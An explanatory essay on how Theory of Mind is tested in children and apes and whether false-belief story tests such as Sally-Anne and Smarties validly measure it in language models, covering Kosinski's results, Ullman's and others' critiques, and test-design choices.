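# Measuring Theory of Mind in AI Systems, and Why Story Tests May Not Generalise

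## What Theory of Mind is and how psychologists test for it

Theory of Mind (ToM) is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others, and to use them to explain and predict what they do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of seeing a woman search her purse and concluding that she wants her phone and thinks it is in there. Psychologists have studied this capacity in apes and children since the late 1970s. More recently, researchers have also tested language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly with short stories borrowed from child psychology. Recent models correctly answer questions about many of these stories, but researchers disagree about what that shows and whether a model that does well on a written story would also keep track of what a real person believes.

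The term "theory of mind" comes from work on chimpanzees by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wrote that an individual has one if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because whoever infers them can use them to predict behaviour. They left open whether the theory had to be good or complete. In a passage quoted in *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001), Premack later asked whether the ape attributes states of mind to another and uses them to predict and explain what the other does.

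Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched four short videotapes of a human actor trying to reach bananas. The bananas hung overhead, lay outside the cage, sat behind a box, or sat behind a box that held heavy cement blocks. The trainer paused each tape near its end, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room so that he could not give her hints. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the tape with the cement blocks.

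Premack and Woodruff favoured the explanation that Sarah believed the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They could rule out that she was matching objects in the photograph to objects on the screen, because every scene contained all the objects. But Sarah had spent years reaching and climbing for things herself, so she might only have been completing a familiar sequence, without thinking about what the actor had in mind. They admitted that this first experiment could not decide between these two explanations.

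### Why the belief has to be false

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jonathan Bennett were among those who published commentaries on the article. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) sets out the argument that Dennett and others made. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket, and one individual watches another look for food. The watcher expects the searcher to go to the basket. The watcher may have worked out what the searcher believes, or may simply know where the chocolate is and expect hungry individuals to end up where the food is. As long as the searcher's belief is true, both methods give the same prediction, so no number of correct predictions can show which one the watcher used. If the searcher wrongly believes that the chocolate is somewhere else, only a watcher who works from that belief will predict correctly.

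Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, suggested arranging this by letting the chimpanzee see a key turned, or a box sneaked away, while the actor is not looking. He also cautioned that an action reveals what someone thinks only if we already know what they want, so a test of belief has to settle the desire first. This still applies to test stories, where a character who has stopped wanting the chocolate might look anywhere. Bennett also held that crediting Sarah with beliefs about beliefs was justified only if predicting the actor from behaviour alone would have required much more complicated reasoning. That standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because the experimenter has to look for simple alternatives.

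### The two standard tasks

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the argument into a test for children in 1983. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) retell the test's story in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child has to say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, but a child who goes by where the chocolate actually is picks the drawer.

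Wimmer and Perner gave children two such sketches. According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, because the child had lost track of where the object started out in only about a fifth of the 4–6-year-olds' errors.

Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task in 1985 so that they could use it with autistic children, and their version is the one most people know. In it, a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look for the marble. Of 27 children without a diagnosis, 23 (85%) answered correctly, as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome (86%). Only 4 of 20 autistic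 children (20%) did. Later studies kept finding some autistic children who pass, and researchers have become less sure that a missing ToM explains autism. Psychologists call the task unexpected transfer, and it remains a standard test of ToM.

Experimenters normally also ask control questions about where the marble really is and where Sally put it. A child who cannot answer these has not followed the story, so the child's answer about Sally means very little. The controls also catch some answers that are right by luck, as a comparison of three ways of answering shows.

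| Question | Working from Sally's belief | Working from the facts | Always naming the first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will Sally look? | basket | box | basket |
| Where is the marble really? | box | box | basket |
| Where did Sally put it? | basket | basket | basket |
| Where will Sally look if she saw Anne move it? | box | box | basket |

The last row is a true-belief control, a matched story in which the character knows the truth. Researchers need it because someone could answer both factual questions correctly and still name the first place out of habit whenever the question is about Sally.

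The other standard task is called unexpected contents. Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer introduced it in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987), and Barreau and Morton describe it step by step in *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (1999). An experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a British sweet, and asks what is inside. The child says "Smarties." The experimenter opens the tube to show that it holds pencils, puts them back, closes the lid and asks, "When you first saw this tube, what did you think was in it?" About 70% of 3-year-olds say pencils, less than ten seconds after they said Smarties. The experimenter can also ask what someone who has never looked inside will think is in the tube.

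Barreau and Morton thought many of these children had overwritten the old belief in memory, rather than having no idea that a belief can be wrong. They tested this by emptying the tube into a bag without letting the child see the contents, then putting the tube away before showing the child what had been inside. More children could then report what they had thought was in the tube. Earlier experiments by Norman Freeman and Hazel Lacohée also suggest that memory is part of the difficulty. When children posted a picture of Smarties into a box before the tube was opened, 86% later remembered their mistaken belief. Surprisingly, real Smarties hardly helped. In one study, children ate the sweets and still maintained that they had expected pencils.

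Unexpected transfer has its own extra demands. Bloom and German point out that the child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not see the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should* look. One way to find out how much these demands matter is to use a task of similar difficulty that doesn't involve beliefs. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes one that Deborah Zaitchik devised in 1990. Sally photographs the ball in its first place, Anne moves it, and the child predicts where the ball will be in the picture. Three-year-olds fail this too, so their failure on the false-belief task may have little to do with belief in particular. Older autistic children pass it but still fail the false-belief task, which is better evidence of a specific difficulty with beliefs.

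### When children pass, and beliefs about beliefs

Children are usually said to start passing false-belief tests at about age four. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies to estimate the age more exactly. At 30 months children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time, at 44 months they were right half the time, and from about 48 months they did reliably better than chance. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, rose 2.94-fold with each year of age. Even odds at 44 months therefore become 2.94 to 1 at 56 months, or about 75% correct. The youngest children scored well below the 50% that guessing would have produced because they kept giving the object's real location.

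The form of the task made little difference. Performance followed the same curve with age whether the task used unexpected transfer or unexpected contents, whether children were asked where Maxi would look, what he would think or what he would say, and whether the characters were puppets, drawings or real people. Presenting the switch as a deliberate trick helped older and younger children alike. Children in some countries pass earlier than in others, but everywhere they go from mostly wrong to mostly right. Wellman and colleagues' pooled results showed no significant difference between questions about a child's own earlier belief and questions about someone else's, but that finding has needed revision. *Growing out of your own mind* (Sobel, 2023) examined 91 papers and datasets on unexpected contents, then more than 1,200 children tested in a single laboratory. Three-year-olds did better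 on questions about their own earlier belief, while older children did better on questions about another person's, so the two questions may not measure quite the same ability.

Understanding false belief is also only one part of ToM. OECS describes a sequence in which Western preschoolers first understand that people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, then that someone may not know something. They understand false belief next, and hidden emotion (feeling one thing and showing another) last. In China, Japan and Singapore, the second and third steps are reversed. Some researchers think infants already understand false belief, but most still think this understanding develops in the preschool years, and it remains unclear whether apes have it.

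All the questions so far concern first-order beliefs, which are about the world, such as Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket. A second-order belief is about somebody else's belief. Gross, in *Inferring mental states from animated faces in autism*, gives an example with the same dolls: Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. In a test of this, Sally secretly watches through the window as Anne moves the marble to the box. Sally now knows where it is, but Anne doesn't know she was seen and expects Sally to look in the basket. So "Where will Sally look?" and "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" have different answers. Children generally manage the second-order question in their early school years, some years after the first-order one. Further layers are possible (Anne thinks that Sally thinks that Anne thinks), but Premack and Woodruff thought that about four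 were enough to make a human uncomfortable.

### Putting a story to a language model

A language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the numbers inside it so that the word that actually follows gets a higher probability. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The training text includes psychology papers, textbooks and encyclopedia articles that tell the story of Sally and Anne and explain the answer, which three-year-olds taking the test have not read. Bloom and German wrote that it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed a false-belief task. That was reasonable, because neither could have learned the answer by reading. A language model could have, so researchers need to rule out that explanation when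 one passes.

A researcher can test a model by stopping the story at "Sally will look for her marble in the" and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "basket" and "box". The model passes if P(basket | *s*), the probability of "basket" given the story so far (*s*), is larger than P(box | *s*). When an answer consists of two pieces, *a* and *b*, its probability is the product P(*a* | *s*) × P(*b* | *s*, *a*). Longer answers tend to be less probable for that reason alone, so the candidates should be of similar length. This method shows how strongly the model favours one answer over the other, whereas a written reply shows only which answer it gave. However, the method requires access to the probabilities, which companies do not always provide, and it does not let the model write out any reasoning first.

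The alternative is to ask "Where will Sally look for her marble?" and mark the model's written answer. This is closer to how people use these systems, and it lets a model work through the story before answering. It also adds sources of error. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The phrasing of the question can also affect the answer, and somebody has to decide whether a long or hedged reply counts as correct.

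Testing for ToM in AI matters because people now use language models as tutors and advisers, and increasingly to negotiate on their behalf. A tutor has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood, and a negotiator has to judge what the other side wants and thinks it can get. The same ability is useful for misleading people. OECS links the growth of ToM in children to their friendships, lying and persuasion strategies. Wimmer and Perner had seen the connection with deception in 1983, when they continued their sketches so that the character wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to deceive a rival about it. Children who knew where he would search were also right 85% of the time about what he would say. The correct answer was that he would send the friend to the place where he wrongly believed the object was, and the rival to the other place, where it really was.

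## Deciding what the test is meant to show

Someone who gives a chatbot the Sally-Anne story may want to know whether it gives the same answers as people, or whether it reaches them in the same way. A correct answer alone doesn't show how the chatbot reached it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement about theory of mind in language models to researchers not making clear which of the two they mean. They point out that most of the favourable evidence shows that models match people's answers, while most of the unfavourable evidence comes from attempts to show that models reach their answers differently. These findings are compatible, because a model can match people's answers while reaching them differently.

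### Matching answers and matching computations

In Hu and colleagues' scheme, an observer sees somebody's actions, *A*, and uses some computation *f* to reach a judgement, *M*, about the mental states that caused them, so *M* = *f*(*A*). A model that reads about the same actions produces its own judgement, *M′* = *f′*(*A*). The weakest claim a researcher can make is that *M* = *M′*, meaning that the model's judgements agree with people's. A stronger claim is that *f* = *f′*, meaning that the model also uses the computation people use. A still stronger claim is that this shared computation is theory-like, meaning that it contains a causal model of how mental states produce actions and runs that model in reverse to infer mental states from actions. Establishing the theory-like claim also establishes the two weaker ones, but agreement between *M* and *M′* leaves both stronger claims open.

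In multiplication, for example, a program could look up a product in a stored table or work it out by the method children learn at school. For numbers in the table, nobody could tell from the answers which it had done. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, uses this comparison in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He imagines a machine that gets a hundred questions like 3 × 7 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Ullman argues that we should not average these results and credit the machine with more than 99% success at multiplication, because the one failure suggests that it never had the general method.

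Psychologists also disagree about what *f* is for ToM, even in people. Some think we use a theory of how minds work. Others think we imagine ourselves in the other person's position and see what we would decide, or that we read some mental states directly from visible features such as how a person moves. Even if psychologists agreed, researchers would still have to decide what it means for a computation described in terms of beliefs and goals to be "the same" as activity spread across a neural network. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it open.

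### Working backwards from an action to a belief

The theory-like proposal has a mathematical version, which cognitive scientists call inverse planning. Planning takes people from what they want and believe to what they do. An observer who knows roughly how people plan can go the other way, using Bayes' rule:

P(*M* | *A*) = P(*A* | *M*) × P(*M*) / P(*A*)

The probability of a mental state after we see an action depends on how probable that state was beforehand and how likely someone in that state is to take the action. Dividing by P(*A*), the overall probability of the action, makes the probabilities of all the possible mental states add up to 100%.

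This example returns to Maxi and his chocolate, with invented numbers. An observer sees Maxi come into the kitchen and open the cupboard. The observer doesn't know whether Maxi saw his mother move the chocolate to the drawer, and so gives a 50% probability to Maxi believing it is still in the cupboard and 50% to him believing it is in the drawer. Maxi probably wants chocolate (80%), but he may want juice (20%), which he knows is in the cupboard. Whichever he wants, there is a 90% chance that he goes to where he thinks it is.

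| Maxi wants | He thinks the chocolate is in the | Probability beforehand | Probability that he opens the cupboard | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate | cupboard | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 62.1% |
| chocolate | drawer | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 6.9% |
| juice | cupboard | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 15.5% |
| juice | drawer | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 15.5% |

The products add up to 0.58, and dividing each by 0.58 gives the last column. The observer now thinks it 77.6% likely that Maxi believes the chocolate is in the cupboard (62.1% plus 15.5%). An observer certain that Maxi wanted chocolate would have reached 90%. As Bennett pointed out in 1978, an action reveals a belief only to someone who knows the desire. Later evidence about the desire can also sharpen an earlier judgement about the belief. Suppose Maxi ignores the juice and shuts the cupboard again, which he would do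 95% of the time if he had come for chocolate and 5% if he had come for juice. The probability that he believed the chocolate was there when he opened the cupboard then rises to 89%.

An observer who reasons like this can adapt to new situations with little extra work. If it turns out that Maxi watched the move through a window, the observer only has to change the starting probability of Maxi's belief. This flexibility is a large part of why researchers care about *f*.

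The standard false-belief stories do not test much of this. They describe what Sally saw and what she wants, then ask what she will think or do, so a reader who has a causal model of minds only needs to run it forwards. Hu and colleagues prefer tests that examine more of the computation. One they recommend, BigToM, uses a language model to generate stories from a diagram of how observations, desires, beliefs and actions depend on one another, so a researcher can change one and ask about another. Another, AGENT, tests whether a system expects people to save effort. A system might learn from scenes in which someone crosses a bridge rather than walking around a pit, then face a new scene that tests the same principle, in which someone can go through a hole in a barrier. Hu and colleagues think that having a definite computation in mind produces better tests than collecting more behaviours, because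 nobody could list every behaviour that ToM makes possible, though they do not insist that inverse planning is the right account of people.

### Kosinski's dilemma

A system built only to pass a test can also pass it, as Hu and colleagues show with the mirror test. A researcher puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and holds up a mirror. Touching one's own forehead, rather than the reflection, counts as self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view, and the robot would pass. This would not show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test never measured self-recognition in children, because the robot follows a rule that we have no reason to think children use.

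The engineer's reasoning resembles a dilemma that Michal Kosinski posed early in 2023, after finding that recent language models could solve false-belief tasks. In Ullman's paraphrase, either we accept that the standard tests are valid and conclude that models that pass them have ToM, or we deny that the models have ToM and must re-examine the tests, perhaps giving them up. Ullman read Kosinski as favouring the first option. A later version of Kosinski's paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), is more guarded. It treats memory of similar stories, unnoticed patterns in the wording and real tracking of mental states as possible explanations for the models' success, and leaves readers to decide whether the models have ToM.

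Ullman's first response was that the models he tested did not really pass, because small changes to the stories made them answer wrongly. He expected later models to do better, though, so he also gave a reply that would hold even if they passed. He rejects the dilemma's assumption that a test valid for one kind of test-taker is valid for all of them. Children receive far less language than a model does, and we have reason to think they are built differently. A pass can therefore be good evidence of theory of mind in a child but poor evidence of it in a model.

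Ullman also appeals to the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 argument against judging minds by behaviour alone. Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by finding each reply in an enormous list that people had written in advance. However good its replies, he argued, the machine has no intelligence of its own, because people did all the thinking when they wrote the list. So whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. Ullman's everyday example is a recorded voice that wishes us a nice day whenever a sensor detects us. It would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words, but not to ignore the recording.

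I find the general point hard to resist, but it gives a sceptic less than it may seem to.

The robot example is convincing because we know the rule the robot follows. Nobody has written down such a rule for a language model, so the comparison shows that a model could pass without ToM, but not whether any model does. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that pattern recognition might substitute for ToM. People with ToM wrote the training text and gave the feedback used in later training, so a model may be able to reproduce the results of their reasoning by recognising patterns.

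### What would change a sceptic's mind

Ullman recommends starting from a strong presumption that a model lacks ToM, because people readily see minds where there are none, much as they see faces in clouds. He also declined to publish a systematic way of generating altered stories, because developers could train models on those stories without the models learning anything general. Together these positions can look unfalsifiable, since a model that fails is taken to lack ToM and one that passes is taken to have probably seen something similar.

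Ullman thinks that a machine could in principle have any human mental ability, and he cites existing programs that infer beliefs and goals by methods like the one in the table above. Evidence about a model's internal computation could therefore change his conclusion, and so could behaviour that a model without ToM would be unlikely to produce. If a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that a model tracks beliefs, and expects it to pass a well-known story 95% of the time if it tracks beliefs and 80% of the time if it doesn't, a pass raises the 5% only to about 6%. With a task so unfamiliar that these chances are 90% and 10%, one pass raises the 5% to 32%, and a pass on a second, independent task raises it to 81%. The tasks have to be independent because passing a hundred stories that can all be solved by the same shortcut is little more evidence than passing one.

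Pang and colleagues ask for roughly this kind of evidence. They want tasks that differ from the published ones in their whole pattern, not just in names and objects, and several lines of evidence that point the same way. They also suggest giving an older model extra training. If its scores rose sharply, patterns in the training data could be enough to explain the performance of newer models. That result would be harder to interpret than this suggests. Kosinski argues that children, too, seem to develop ToM partly through exposure to stories and situations in which people have different beliefs, so learning from examples would not by itself show that the model had learned a trick.

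Testers also need to know that the model has stayed the same. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which a company updates its model on the items it failed. The model then passes those items, just as a multiplication table gives the right product once somebody adds the missing entry. They recommend openly available models that nobody updates between tests.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, object that Ullman treats ToM as something a system either has completely or lacks. They argue that failure on some altered stories would show that a model has no ToM only if that assumption were true. Abilities like this vary by degree, even among people, and Keller and Eisenmann see no good reason to dwell on failures while dismissing successes. This is a fair criticism of inferring from failures that a model has no ToM. It does not answer Ullman's other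 argument, that success can mean different things in children and machines, which would hold even if a model never failed.

Claims that a model has ToM should also be falsifiable. Kosinski writes that even a well-designed study cannot prove that language models lack ToM, just as flocks of white swans cannot prove that there are no black ones. The same limit applies to testing any claim that something exists somewhere. But someone who says that a particular model has ToM should be able to say which failures would count against that claim.

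### Whether reliable behaviour is enough

Some people think the search for *f* is a mistake, because having ToM need mean no more than reliably behaving as if one understood other minds. Kosinski traces this view to Alan Turing and Daniel Dennett, who, he says, held that we can find out whether anything thinks or understands only by observing its behaviour. Turing noted that we don't demand proof of thought from one another, and follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Dennett himself held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it does. By extension, a model would have ToM if we could reliably predict its behaviour by supposing that it works out what others believe, even if it didn't do so in the way humans do.

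The best-known objection is John Searle's Chinese Room. An English speaker sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. From outside, the person seems to understand Chinese, but Searle argues that they understand none of it, and that a computer running a program doesn't understand either. Kosinski agrees that there is no understanding in the room, but he thinks it is a poor picture of a neural network. In his alternative, every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain is replaced by a tiny room whose operator follows instructions and does exactly what the neuron did. He argues that the whole would still understand Chinese, although no operator does. He concludes that ToM must appear somewhere between a single neuron and the full replica, and that present-day models also lie between the two.

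This argument counts against the view that a machine made of simple rule-following parts could never have ToM, but it gives much less support to the view that behaviour is enough. The replica copies the brain neuron by neuron, so it preserves the computation as well as the behaviour, and Ullman could grant it ToM. A system with the right behaviour but a quite different computation, such as Block's machine, would separate Ullman's view from the view that behaviour is enough.

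Another deflationary argument is that language models only predict the next word and so cannot have anything like ToM. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that such claims need further justification. Keller and Eisenmann add that evolution favours only survival and reproduction, yet animals came to defend territories and form social bonds. We cannot infer a model's computation from how it was trained.

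Kosinski also argues that the difference between having ToM and behaving as if one had it is largely meaningless in practice. This is often right for a fixed job. A company that wants software to sort customer complaints by what the customer has misunderstood can test it on thousands of real complaints and ignore how it works. The difference matters when nobody can test all the situations in which people will use the system. The computation determines what the system does in the untested ones, so even someone who cares only about behaviour has a reason to ask about *f*.

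Keller and Eisenmann describe a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues that avoids a dispute over a single word. On an ability-based account, a machine understands something if it performs well enough, while a model-based account also requires suitable internal representations. Because the same machine can meet one standard and fail the other, a report that a model "has ToM" is incomplete unless the researchers specify which standard they applied.

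### What the tests measure in people

Kosinski's dilemma also assumes that the tests work in people. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures its construct validity. Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2024), in *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, describe the usual checks. Different tests of the same capacity should give similar results, even when one uses stories and another uses films (convergent validity). A test should not simply measure something else, such as vocabulary (discriminant validity). Scores should also be related to things outside the test that depend on the capacity, such as how well people get on with others. Yeung and colleagues found little evidence of this kind in 273 studies, which used 75 different measures with adults. Many of the tests were so easy that most adults scored near the top, and the relations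 between tests were inconsistent.

*What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (Quesque and Rossetti, 2020) concludes that most of the classic tests do not require anyone to represent another person's mental state. Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, summarise the two criteria behind this conclusion. A test-taker must represent what is in someone else's mind, and must be able to do so when it conflicts with reality or with another person's view. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test shows photographs of the area around people's eyes and offers four words, such as "suspicious", for what each person is thinking or feeling. On Quesque and Rossetti's analysis it fails, because recognising a facial expression is enough to choose the word. False-belief tasks, which are at the centre of the dispute over language models, meet both criteria. This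 makes it harder to escape Kosinski's dilemma by saying that the tests were never any good.

In *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, Warnell and Redcay (2019) gave a range of ToM tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. In every age group, a person's score on one test barely predicted their score on another. Montgomery and colleagues report that the correlations among adults ran from −0.115 to 0.125, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other, so even the highest of these accounts for less than 2%.

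Some of this weakness may come from imprecise tests. If two tests have reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂ (roughly, how consistent each test's results are when it is repeated), the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(*r*₁ × *r*₂). With reliabilities of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as 0.3. Imprecision of that size could not reduce a strong relation to almost nothing. Easy tests cannot be the whole explanation either, since scores in Warnell and Redcay's study varied widely. Montgomery and colleagues criticise the study for choosing varied tests without a theory of which ones should correlate, and for not accounting for language skills or executive function (the ability to control attention and hold back a first response) in the adults.

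Montgomery and colleagues gave five ToM tests to 207 adults with an average age of 19. After they allowed for such differences, the tests were related, but mostly very weakly. The strongest link was between false-belief stories with several layers of belief and the Strange Stories, in which people explain why a character said something that wasn't literally true. Those two formed a group with a test in which people describe moving shapes. Quesque and Rossetti's analysis had put the moving shapes in a different category, so the results only partly support it. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that all three tests involve explaining what characters do within a narrative, an ability that was more closely related to vocabulary than to executive function. If they are right, the part of ToM on which the human tests agree best is close to what language models get the most training in.

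Because the correlations between tests are weak, a score on one test cannot be treated as a measure of ToM in general, for a person or for a model. False-belief tasks may still be useful, however. A correlation reflects differences between people, and nearly all adults understand that beliefs can be false. They differ in how readily and accurately they use that understanding, so two tests could rank people differently even if both require it.

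Kosinski found that test scores agreed much more closely in language models. Across the eleven models he tested, scores on unexpected contents and unexpected transfer had a correlation of 0.98, which he takes as a sign that a single ability, perhaps detecting false beliefs, lies behind both. But his models ranged from early ones that solved nothing to GPT-4, which solved most of the tasks. If we tested toddlers and adults together, almost any two tests would correlate strongly, because the adults would do better on both. Montgomery and colleagues chose adults of similar age to avoid this problem. A comparable check on language models would use models of similar general ability and ToM tests that look less alike.

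### When a test measures different things in people and models

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) describes a test that seems to have measured something different in models than in people. The study compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on several tests, including one on faux pas, in which a character says something hurtful or awkward without realising it. LLaMA2 did better than people on the faux pas test and GPT-4 did badly, although GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs. The researchers then varied how likely it was that the speaker had known the relevant fact, and found that the original scores ranked the models in the wrong order. LLaMA2's success was illusory and may have come from a bias towards saying that the speaker didn't know, which is the right answer in a faux pas story. GPT scored poorly because it was reluctant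 to commit to a conclusion, not because it couldn't draw the inference.

Before psychologists use a test to compare two groups of people, they check that it relates to the capacity in the same way in both, which they call measurement invariance. Comparisons between models and children usually skip that check. Kosinski reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of his tasks, on a par with six-year-olds. The figures may well be accurate, but they do not show that GPT-4 understands other people as well as a six-year-old does. A child who fails may have lost track of the story or been unable to resist saying where the object really is. A model has the whole story in its input and may fail for reasons that would never affect a child.

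The same story can put different demands on children and models. Children usually watch dolls act it out and choose what to look at. A model reads a description, and as Hu and colleagues point out, readers expect a writer to mention things for a reason. In one story from a published test set, a hard drive holds audio files but is "confusingly" labelled "video files". An engineer finds the drive, and her boss tells her to ignore the label. Readers may take the word "confusingly" as a hint that somebody will be confused, and a model trained to be cooperative may follow that hint to the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list such auxiliary demands, add control questions to test for each separately, and give the same items to people instead of assuming they would get them all right.

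How many of a test's other demands a tester should remove depends on what the result is for. A scientist who wants to know whether a model can represent a false belief should remove as many as possible, and should not count an error that came from misreading the word "confusingly". Hu and colleagues accept a harsher standard for a product that could cause emotional or physical harm. Its developer has good reason to leave the distractions in and count every error, because a misunderstanding is just as bad for the user when the wording caused it.

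## Giving a model the stories and scoring its answers

Kosinski's experiment started much of the argument about language models and involved most of the choices anyone running a story test has to make. He gave 40 false-belief tasks, half unexpected contents and half unexpected transfer, to eleven models from 2018 to 2023. The smaller and older models solved none. GPT-3-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, which he compared with six-year-old children's performance. These figures depend heavily on what he counted as solving a task. Under an earlier, looser rule, davinci-003 had scored 90%.

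### Writing the stories and their controls

The classic stories are widely available online, so a tester has to write new ones. For Kosinski's study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote them in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September 2021. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label and doesn't look inside. The story mentions popcorn and chocolate equally often, so a model cannot succeed by repeating the more frequent word.

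Each story came with three true-belief controls, and Kosinski then reversed all four versions by swapping the two foods.

| Version | What happens | Sam thinks the bag holds | Sam thinks, when the foods are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | She reads the wrong label and doesn't look inside | chocolate | popcorn |
| Open container | She looks inside, then reads the wrong label | popcorn | chocolate |
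| Correct label | She reads a label that matches the contents | popcorn | chocolate |
| Informed | A cousin tells her what is inside, and she believes it | popcorn | chocolate |

A model that assumes characters in such stories are always mistaken gets only the first row right. One that expects people to phone their friends about chocolate gets half the answers right, regardless of what happens in the story.

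The controls made a large difference. Davinci-003 fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories on his reviewers' advice, and to 20% when he added the true-belief versions. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still reports the early results for davinci-003, a score of 93% and performance at the level of a nine-year-old.

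True-belief stories also help explain failures. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them as a comprehension baseline. If a model cannot say what a well-informed character believes, it has probably misread the story, so its failure on the false-belief version reveals little about ToM.

Writing stories by hand is slow, and forty is not many. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues produced thousands for BigToM, the test that Hu and colleagues recommend. The diagram of perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions behind BigToM serves as a causal template, and GPT-4 writes one sentence for each part. In one example, a barista called Noor wants to make a latte with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. GPT-4 also writes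 a sentence in which Noor sees the swap, one in which she doesn't, and the action she would take in each case.

A program can now assemble the sentences each test needs. Noor has a true belief if the story includes the sentence in which she sees the swap, and a false belief if it includes the one in which she doesn't. The two stories are otherwise identical, so a change in the model's answer must come from that sentence. The tester can ask what Noor believes or what she will do. The tester can also leave out whether she saw the swap, say that she used the milk in the pitcher, and ask what she must have believed. Ordinary false-belief stories don't test this backward inference from action to belief. In a further control, an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play, replaces the swap. With 200 filled-in templates and 25 combinations of sentences, Gandhi and colleagues had 5,000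 test items.

GPT-4 both wrote the stories and took the test, which may look circular. Gandhi and colleagues reply that writing a plausible next sentence is different from working out a fact that the finished story omits, and that GPT-4 made mistakes on its own stories. They also had another model, Claude 2, write a second set. GPT-4 scored about as well on that set as on its own, and better than Claude 2 did, which addresses the worry that a model has an advantage on stories it wrote. However, about 3% of the machine-written stories contained errors of common sense, and the sentences tended to have similar structures.

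### Choosing how the model answers

Kosinski asked the models to complete a sentence in which Sam phones a friend and says what her bag is full of. The sentence broke off just before the name of the food, so the first word of the reply normally contained the answer and a computer could mark hundreds of thousands of responses. A second unfinished sentence, in which Sam looks inside the bag, tested whether the model could identify what was really there. This marking occasionally penalises a reasonable reply. In a story about a detective and a mislabelled container, a model might write that the detective had found "valuable evidence" instead of naming bullets or pills. Kosinski counted such replies as wrong, although he acknowledged that some were not clearly mistaken.

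Asking a question instead of giving the model a sentence to complete can change the result. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (Van Dijk, 2025) reprints a 2023 study by Van Duijn, Van Dijk and colleagues in which davinci-003 did surprisingly badly on Sally-Anne stories. They had asked it open questions, and they think this probably explains why Kosinski got better results from the same model. Sean Trott and colleagues have since compared questions with completions across 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports their finding that larger models were more sensitive to what a story implied about a character's knowledge.

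Testers who can see a model's probabilities have to decide which words count as the same answer. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, gave models statements to judge true or false. They added the probabilities of "True", "true" and "TRUE", then divided by the total for those three and the same three spellings of "false". They counted the model's answer as "true" if the result was above 50%. Suppose the three spellings of "true" have probabilities of 30%, 10% and 2%, and those of "false" have 35%, 3% and 1%. The most probable single word is "False", but the model's answer is "true", because 42 / (42 + 39) is about 52%. In practice, scoring by the most probable single word gave almost identical results.

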